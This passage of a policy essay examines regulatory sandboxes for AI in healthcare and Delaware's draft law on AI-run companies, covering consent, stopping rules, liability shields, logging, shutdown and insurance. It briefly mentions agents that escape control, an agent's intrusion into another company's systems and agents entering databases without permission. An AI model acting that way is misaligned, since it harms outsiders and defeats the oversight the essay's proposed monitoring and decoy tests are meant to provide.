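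The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. This answered the immediate safety concern but not the objection to the later stages, when the doctor's check comes too late or not at all.

One practical dispute concerns medical records. A patient may not know that a recent blood test showed failing kidneys, which can make the diabetes drug metformin unsafe. In May the state considered requiring access to the patient's existing records (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026). It later named better access to records as one of the pilot's improvements, removed one drug from the list, and formed a working group with the board.

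Mello also warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it first received (TechTarget, *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*). Utah has already widened its programme. In October it let another company's AI write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of review by doctors (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). By then four companies had pilots and two large health systems had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Officials have also asked the medical board to help assess about 40 more proposals.

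Doctronic's pilot was still in its first stage in August. Its original 12-month term ended on 24 October 2026, so it still has legal protection in December only if the state granted the extension the agreement allows.

### The FDA's digital health pilot

Utah cannot waive federal law, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene there, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The FDA has its own scheme, TEMPO, for devices that help treat long-term conditions such as heart disease, muscle and joint problems, and depression.

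TEMPO relies on enforcement discretion, which, like a no-action letter, leaves the rule in place. A maker can ask FDA not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Announces Pilot to Promote Access to Digital Health Devices*. In return, it must collect and report data on how the device performs in real use. FDA's *TEMPO Digital Health Devices Pilot* limits the offer to care under ACCESS, a new way for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, to pay for treating chronic illness.

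The FDA expected to start asking interested makers for more details in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *TEMPO pilot enrollment begins*. McDermott's *FDA launches TEMPO pilot* gives 5 July as the launch date for ACCESS. On that timetable, the devices would have had at most five months of use by December, too short a time to show much about a long-term illness.

A patient injured by a TEMPO device may be in a better legal position than one injured by a device that passed the FDA's strictest review, because a maker that skipped that review could hardly use *Riegel* as a defence.

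### Singapore's telemedicine sandbox

Singapore has a longer record, although its sandbox tested online consultations with human doctors, not AI. The health ministry opened it in April 2018 because existing law did not cover such services. Participants could offer them within the ministry's safety limits. The ministry closed the sandbox in February 2021 after deciding that it had served its purpose, according to Sidley's *Singapore to License Telemedicine Service Providers From 2022* (2021).

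By then, the ministry and the companies had worked out standards for running such a service. According to the Singapore Ministry of Health's *Voluntary Listing of Direct Telemedicine Service Providers*, close to 500 providers had declared that they met these standards before licensing began. Development Asia (2026) contrasts this narrow scheme, which informed legislation, with a broader British one that covered AI diagnosis and digital triage and led to inspection frameworks and non-binding guidance. A regulator may find it easier to write a law after studying one kind of service closely.

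MaNaDr joined the sandbox in September 2018, according to Conventus Law (2018). In 2024 the ministry said it would revoke MaNaDr Clinic's licence after investigating its very short online consultations (Magzter's *Telemedicine Providers Under Fire for Unethically Short Consultations*). One clinic's failure does not discredit the sandbox, but it shows that a provider can take part in a supervised trial and still fall below the standard years later, when it has many more patients and less supervision.

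### The safeguards of clinical trials

Medicine had rules for experiments on people long before it had regulatory sandboxes. An independent ethics committee reviews the plan, and participants must normally consent after learning the risks. In larger or riskier trials, a separate committee watches the results and can recommend stopping. In 2002, American researchers halted a trial of hormone treatment in more than 16,000 women, part of the Women's Health Initiative, after the number of breast cancers exceeded a limit they had set in advance.

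British drug companies that follow their trade association's guidelines compensate people injured in their trials without requiring proof of fault. US federal rules do not require compensation, but researchers must tell participants in riskier studies whether any is available.

| Safeguard | Clinical trial | Utah's Doctronic pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics review | An independent committee approves the plan | Officials consulted medical specialists, but the agreement requires no ethics committee |
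| Informed consent | Participants agree and can withdraw | Patients agree and can ask for a doctor at any point |
| Stopping rules | Researchers often set limits in advance | The state can end the pilot at any time, but the agreement sets no level of harm that would end it |
| Compensation | Sometimes paid without proof of fault | Patients can sue, and the company has malpractice cover |

Utah therefore keeps most of the protection that consent provides and about as much compensation as many American trials offer. Its rules are weakest on when to stop the pilot, because the agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each stage, including how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no passing score. Officials who have publicly defended a pilot may find it hard to decide that 91% agreement was too low.

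The Airlock does not authorize firms to treat patients, so a firm trying an unapproved device on them would still need the ordinary permissions for a clinical investigation. TEMPO's relief, however, can extend to the rules on investigational devices, which normally require ethics review and consent in an American device study. How well TEMPO protects patients will depend on the conditions the FDA attaches.

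### Patients, approvals and rules

Changes to rules are the easiest result to see. Singapore's sandbox helped shape licensing, and the Airlock informed recommendations that the British government has accepted. Neither result shows that the new rules are better, but both schemes were useful to regulators.

Time to approval is a poor measure of the Airlock because the scheme does not grant approval and has had too few participants for a useful comparison. TEMPO could provide better evidence, since its participants can use the data they collect to support later FDA applications. Utah plans to measure how long patients wait for a renewal, but only in the third stage.

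The evidence is thinnest on patient outcomes, which matter most. Utah said in its spring update that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Agreement rates show how often a doctor would have made the same decision, but not whether patients' health improved. Doctronic argues that the pilot keeps people on their medicines by making renewals easier. The state could test this by comparing how many patients run out of tablets, or go to hospital, with and without the system. Under ACCESS, Medicare is to publish results adjusted for how ill patients were, which may allow a similar comparison for the devices in TEMPO.

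### Why health sandboxes avoid live learning

These schemes mostly advise on software that stays fixed between updates, or supervise its use. Device regulators approve a particular version for a particular purpose, and firms that want to experiment on patients can already do so legally through clinical trials. Medical feedback is also slow. A lending agent receives a customer's answer to an offer within minutes, but a badly chosen 90-day prescription renewal may cause no visible harm until the tablets are nearly finished.

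Slow feedback can also bias what a system learns. A doctor can flag an overcautious referral the same day, but the harm from a wrong approval may appear months later, or the company may never hear of it. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If it relied mainly on the doctors' quick complaints, it could eliminate some of the 193 justified referrals in the example along with the 87 needless ones. Utah's officials say they are in no hurry to reduce overcaution.

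It is unclear how much, if at all, Doctronic's system will learn from patients. The agreement provides for "feedback loops" that bring clinical outcomes into training, but the company has said publicly that it will not train future models on patient data, according to JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*. Both can be true if the outcomes come from a source other than patient data, but the state should find out whether they do before the second stage.

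Doctors have run trials that learn during treatment before. In a trial published in 1985, doctors in Michigan tested a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of newborns with failing lungs. Random assignment increasingly favoured whichever treatment was doing better. One baby received standard care and died, while the 11 treated with the machine survived. The method exposed very few babies to the worse treatment, but many doctors were unconvinced by a comparison group of one, and later trials gave standard care to more babies. If an AI agent explored as little as possible, its developers would likewise have too little comparison data to convince doctors that its choices were better.

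### A study that could settle it

A useful study would compare a locked system with one that learns, on the same task and with the same human checks. Researchers would let the learning system explore only options that doctors already consider acceptable, such as different times to remind a patient about a blood test. In the HeartSteps studies in the United States, an algorithm similarly learned when to prompt people with high blood pressure to walk, a low-risk task because a badly timed prompt is annoying but rarely dangerous.

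The study would have to be large. Suppose 1% of patients have a serious medication problem under the locked system, and researchers want to rule out a rise of half a percentage point under the learning one. If the two systems are in fact equally safe, an 80% chance of showing it would require roughly this many patients in each group:

$$n \approx 6.18 \times \frac{2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99}{0.005^2} \approx 4{,}900$$

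That is about 9,800 patients altogether, nearly eight times as many as in the first two stages of Utah's pilot. As in a finance study, researchers would also need many separate copies of the agent, each learning from different clinics.

They could also set a stopping rule in advance. Among the first 500 patients in the learning group, they would expect about five serious problems. Eleven or more would occur by chance only a little over 1% of the time, so the study could stop at eleven. Each update should go to a few patients first. Drug researchers learned this in London in 2006, when six volunteers received an experimental antibody within minutes of one another and all suffered organ failure.

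The sponsor should pay for injuries without requiring proof of fault, because patients in the learning group take a risk partly to benefit later patients. An ethics committee should also ask why the system needs to learn during treatment. If developers could get the same improvement by retraining it every few months on past records, even a small extra risk would be hard to justify.

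## Could a regulatory sandbox hold an AI agent?

Most systems in the finance and health sandboxes did one job for customers the firm could identify. An AI agent with an email account, a budget and internet access can do many jobs and may affect people who have never heard of the trial.

### Why agents are harder to supervise

A regulator usually has authority over one industry in one place. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Luna, an AI agent that handles stock and pricing and hires employees at a shop in San Francisco. A trial of Luna would involve employment law and consumer law from the first day, and another country's law as soon as Luna ordered goods from abroad. An agreement with one regulator would leave the others free to act.

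The main protections in the finance and health trials were consent, refunds and limits on customer numbers. They all depend on the firm knowing who is at risk. OpenAI did not expect its July test to reach Hugging Face, so it could not have asked for that company's consent.

Agents also produce work faster than officials can review it. Sunita Chandrasekaran, a computer scientist at the University of Delaware, told Spotlight Delaware that agents can write about 10,000 pieces of code in a few minutes. An official who spent one minute on each piece would need more than four working weeks to read them all. By then, an agent retrained as often as Cursor's would have changed many times.

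A supervisor therefore has to rely less on watching the agent and more on limits that software enforces and money the firm sets aside before the trial.

### Delaware's proposed AI companies

Delaware, which has nearly 2.3 million registered businesses, is planning a sandbox for agents that run companies. It is still a draft, so it has no results. Legislators asked for the sandbox in July 2025, and Delaware News (2025) reported that the state's AI Commission would write a bill by January 2026. A subcommittee was still working on it in December 2025, according to the *Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission Annual Report 2025* (2025). The draft is dated 2 June 2026. Quinn reported on 19 November that nobody had introduced it yet, and Spotlight Delaware expects it to be introduced next year.

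The Delaware General Assembly's draft, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. An AIC would have a single owner, but an AI agent would manage it. It could sign contracts, own property and be sued in its own name, and it could carry on any lawful business except banking. A committee that includes the Secretary of State, the attorney general and the chief justice would decide which firms to admit. The committee could exempt a firm from a state rule only if the agency that enforces the rule agreed. Each trial could last up to 24 months.

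AICs could deal only with other organisations during a trial, because the draft's definition of a customer excludes individuals. The lender in the earlier example could therefore offer loans to small companies but not to ordinary borrowers. This keeps consumers out of the trial, but it does not protect an outsider whose computer the agent enters. Applicants must describe the risks to outsiders, but the committee only has to decide whether the applicant's plan to protect its customers is good enough.

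The committee could also make agreements with regulators elsewhere, so that a participant could operate in several places. This would help with agents that operate across borders, if other regulators were willing. The record in finance is discouraging, since only two of the 38 firms that applied for a similar cross-border scheme reached live testing.

Under the draft, the AIC's operating agreement must summarise the agent's structure, abilities and training, but the owner can change all three mid-trial without amending the agreement, as long as the summary stays accurate. A summary such as "a language model that sets loan terms and learns from customers' replies" would stay accurate no matter how badly the agent behaved after an update.

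It is stricter about intent. The law would presume that an agent intended its acts and any consequences that a prudent person would have foreseen. It would also presume that the agent and its company knew whatever the agent could work out from its training. Ayres and Balkin proposed a similar presumption about intent. A victim would not need to find a human who meant harm, though this would help only in a claim against the AIC, which might have little money.

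*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, by the head of the company Norm Ai and Delaware's Secretary of State (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), promises legislators "a full record" on which to base permanent law. The draft Act's timetable does not guarantee that record. The Act would expire 36 months after it passed, but the final report would be due up to six months after the last trial ended. If the programme started as late as the draft allows, the report could arrive after the Act had expired. Interim reports are optional, and the public would have no right to see the records that firms submit.

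### Delaware's liability shield

John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a lawyer and the draft's main author, told Spotlight Delaware that firms would join to test an autonomous company behind a liability shield. An ordinary limited liability company already protects its owners from its debts. An AIC's owner would also be protected when victims try to hold the owner liable by arguing that the company was merely the owner's instrument or that it acted as the owner's agent.

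The protection applies if the AIC had adequate capital when the harm happened. The owner loses it by using the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law", or by letting it do business that the owner knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. The draft counts a violation as "willful" even if the person only should have known the conduct was unlawful, so a lender that switched on exploration without programming in the legal cap would probably lose its protection. The protection would matter most when an agent learned something its owner had no reason to expect, which is also when victims already find it hardest to prove fault.

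It is also unclear how much the shield protects the owner. Suppose an AIC has $100,000, enough to count as adequate capital, and its agent does $1 million of damage to another firm's computers. One provision protects the owner from the debt. Another requires the owner to keep adding money so that the AIC always has adequate capital, and lets creditors enforce that duty. Read literally, the second provision would make the owner pay in about $1 million. Legislators should decide which provision prevails, because the victim could receive ten times as much under the second as under the first.

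The shield has drawn criticism. James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor on 26 October for documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) also reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the shield looks too generous and lacks a developed justification.

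In *A Sandbox Approach to Regulating High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2022), Truby and colleagues argued for the opposite combination, with sandboxes complementing strict liability. Strict liability protects the public but may deter small firms that cannot predict what they will owe. A sandbox gives those firms advice and lets them find faults in a small trial, before the faults harm many people.

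In terms of the earlier formula, Truby and colleagues would keep *p*, the share of the harm the firm pays for, close to 1 and use supervision to reduce *h*, the harm. Delaware's shield could lower *p* for the firms whose behaviour is hardest to predict. Truby and colleagues' approach gives a firm a better reason to be careful, but it works only if the firm can pay.

### Singapore's framework and testing programme

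Singapore has taken a gentler approach with its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which guides organisations in using agents responsibly. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts: assess and limit the risks beforehand, make humans meaningfully accountable, add technical controls, and help users act responsibly. The government updated the framework on 20 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

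The framework is voluntary and gives no relief from any law. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A Singaporean lender could follow all the framework's advice and still owe its customers a refund if its agent broke the rules.

Singapore's testing programme began in 2025 with a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. One lesson was that testers may need to examine the steps inside a system as well as its final answer. This is especially important for agents, because an agent can deliver a correct report after entering a database it had no permission to use. The pilot was not designed to measure how often agents break the law. The programme continues as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which also covers agents. Despite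 the name, it offers technical testing but no exemption from rules.

### Terms for a trial

The simplest protection is a limit on what the agent can do and spend. Singapore's framework recommends restricting an agent's access to tools and data, and Delaware would confine each AIC to a stated purpose. Such limits slow learning, since an agent that can make only 500 offers a week learns less than one that can make 10,000. A spending limit also caps only what the agent can pay out, so an agent with a budget of £100 can still delete a company's database.

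Complete logs are the next requirement. Delaware's draft would make the agent document every action in a signed record, and the firm would have to keep its records for at least two years after the trial. That minimum may be too short, because some claims against a dissolved AIC could continue for three years after it published notice of its closure.

Someone must also protect the log from the agent. *Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox* (Waseem, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype test environment built with three Finnish industrial partners. It separates the software that approves requests and keeps records from the software that runs the models, and treats approvals and logs as evidence that others can reuse. Full tracing of each request through the system was only planned. Reading such records takes more work than storing them, so a regulator would need software to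 check every entry and people to check a random sample. Detailed logs also contain customers' private information.

Each agent also needs an identifier. Hugging Face didn't know whose agent was behind its July intrusion until OpenAI's announcement. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier linked to information about it. Delaware would give each AIC a registration number, which the AIC would have to disclose before dealing with a customer. That number identifies the company but not the agent's version, so the log should record the version as well. Websites would have to pay for systems to check the identifiers, and users would lose some privacy. An escaped agent may not show its identifier, so this term helps mainly with agents that are still under control.

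Delaware's draft would require firms to be able to shut their agents down and to report harmful events "promptly". For a fast agent, the shutdown should be automatic. If an agent makes 100 offers a minute, a person who takes five minutes to react will let through another 500. Stopping an agent can also harm customers who are relying on unfinished work, so the draft would require the firm to fulfil any continuing duties after the trial or find someone else to do so.

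### Insurance, bonds and a fund for outsiders

These terms reduce harm, but somebody still has to pay for the harm that remains. Delaware would let an AIC buy insurance but would not require it, whereas South Korea requires insurance or a substitute in its financial sandbox.

Insurance for agents exists, but the market is young and some insurers are retreating. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, began offering them optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. Insurers worry that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once, making the loss hard to spread.

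Specialists are moving the other way. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance for agents with a safety standard and audits. Armilla, a Canadian firm that works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, announced a policy in 2025 that covers claims over an AI system's mistakes if the system has become less accurate than when Armilla assessed it. For example, it might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. This suits a locked system, but an agent that keeps learning would need a new assessment after every update. The policy also wouldn't cover an agent that had overcharged people from the start, because its accuracy would not have fallen.

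A firm that cannot find insurance could post a bond, a third party's promise to pay up to a fixed amount if the firm does not. California already requires firms that test self-driving cars on public roads to show they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds.

The limits on the agent determine how large the bond must be. If every one of the lending agent's 10,000 offers led to a £12 overcharge, the total would be £120,000. At 2%, a bond for that amount would cost £2,400 a year, ten times the £240 that the 20 customers actually lost. Programming the cap would be much cheaper. But nobody can calculate the most a coding agent could cost outsiders, so a bond of any fixed size might be too small.

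A compensation fund could cover claims that are very hard or impossible to win in court. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* proposes such a fund, paid for at least partly by the industry. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau similarly uses a levy on insurers to compensate people hurt by uninsured or untraceable drivers.

Suppose a country has 200 agent trials a year, and each has a 1% chance of causing £500,000 of harm that nobody else will pay for. The fund would need £1 million a year on average, or £5,000 per trial. A flat charge would make careful firms subsidise careless ones, so the fund should charge more for riskier trials and recover its money from the responsible firm whenever it can. A fund would help an outsider who cannot discover whose agent caused the harm more than any of the other terms would, but neither Delaware's draft nor Singapore's framework includes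 a fund.

### How many clean trials are enough

A regulator also needs to know when to let a trial grow. The earlier formula for the chance that *n* independent offers are all lawful gives a simple rule. If a trial finds no violations, the 95% upper bound on *p*, the chance that an offer is unlawful, is the value at which the formula gives 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

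After 10,000 offers with no violations, the regulator could be 95% confident that the lending agent breaks the cap on fewer than 3 offers in 10,000. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 offers without a violation, three times as many as in the lender's whole trial. Even a few violations would considerably raise the number of offers needed.

| Violations found | Offers needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
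|---|---|
| 0 | About 30,000 |
| 1 | About 47,000 |
| 2 | About 63,000 |
| 3 | About 78,000 |

The regulator should fix the number of offers in advance. Otherwise a firm could stop the count when its agent looked best.

Real offers are rarely independent. Suppose the agent makes 100 offers to each of 300 kinds of business, and tends to treat businesses of the same kind alike. If the correlation within each group is 0.1, a standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9. The 30,000 offers then provide as much information as about 2,750 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 1 in 900.

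The result lapses when the agent is updated because the new version has its own value of *p*. The regulator could count the old offers only by assuming that the update did no harm, which is what the test was meant to check. If the lender spreads its 10,000 offers over 30 days and retrains the agent every five hours, each version makes about 69 offers. A clean record over 69 offers shows only that the rate is below about 4%. With the exploration settings in the earlier example, about 71% of versions would make no unlawful experimental offers and would therefore look safe.

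Limits outside the agent avoid this problem because retraining does not change the code that enforces the cap on charges. If loans come in 100 sizes, 60 lengths and 50 prices, there are 300,000 possible offers, and a computer can check how the code treats every one. The result stays valid through every update to the agent until someone changes the code, the law or the list of offers. A regulator should test programmed limits exhaustively where it can, and use statistical tests for rules that nobody can fully program, such as fairness.

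### False assurance

A sandbox may make an agent look safer than it is. Delaware would require each AIC to tell customers that the state does not endorse it. But a customer who sees a state registration number, and learns that the chief justice sat on the committee that admitted the firm, may not believe the disclaimer. The chief justice's role is also awkward because disputes with customers would go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, and appeals from that court go to the chief justice's own court.

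The people promoting the scheme also have a stake in it. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* notes that the public case for AICs came from the official who would run the programme and the founder of the firm building it. Delaware already collects more than $2 billion a year in company taxes and fees, and each AIC would pay $1,000 a year on top of its application fee.

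Supporters reply that agents already operate without this kind of supervision. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee behind the draft, told a June meeting that Morgan Stanley was giving AI agents access to stock trading platforms. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez add that if the United States gives agents no place to operate accountably, they will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court.

The first claim is clearly true, and the 2026 incidents show that unsupervised tests can harm outsiders. But it supports a voluntary sandbox only if the sandbox attracts firms that would otherwise have tested their agents unsupervised. Careful firms may join for the advice and others for the liability shield, but a firm that wants no scrutiny can stay away. The claim about moving offshore is weaker, because Delaware's law applies to an agent that lends to people in Delaware wherever its owner lives.

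A better argument for trials is that they can clarify what the law requires, whether or not they prove an agent safe. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) argues that lawmakers cannot remove all legal uncertainty in advance, and that some of it is useful because developers and regulators have to work out together what a vague requirement means for a real system. It also warns against settling on methods too early. A trial could show a regulator which of an agent's sales tactics are unfair long before there was enough data to estimate how often the agent used them. This is a good reason to run small trials with strict limits, but it does not justify a liability shield.

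### A pilot that could settle it

The most useful pilot would test the supervisors as well as the agent. A regulator could let several lenders use agents to make small loans to businesses, with a programmed cap, a full log, an automatic shutdown and a bond. Independent researchers would then pose as applicants and secretly arrange for some of their applications to receive unlawful offers that got past the cap. Nobody would lose money, because the researchers would control those applications.

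The 3/*n* rule also applies to missed violations. If the researchers planted 60 unlawful offers and the officials caught all of them, the regulator could be 95% confident that its officials miss fewer than 5% of violations of that kind. The researchers should plant another 60 after the agents begin retraining, to test whether the supervision still works as the agents change. The two tests would take 120 offers in total, far fewer than a comparison of supervised and unsupervised lenders, which needs about 9,400 in each group.

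For each planted violation, the researchers would record how long the officials took to notice and how many more offers the agent made before it stopped. They could also place decoy computers outside the test environment to see whether an agent tried to enter them. Insurers could use the records to set premiums. To check for false assurance, the researchers could ask the lenders' real customers whether they thought the state had approved the agent.

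The regulator should publish its standard before the pilot starts. The standard might require officials to catch at least nine in ten planted violations, both before and after retraining, and to stop the agent within 100 further offers. If officials failed only after retraining began, the regulator could still admit locked agents but keep those that learn from customers out of live trials.
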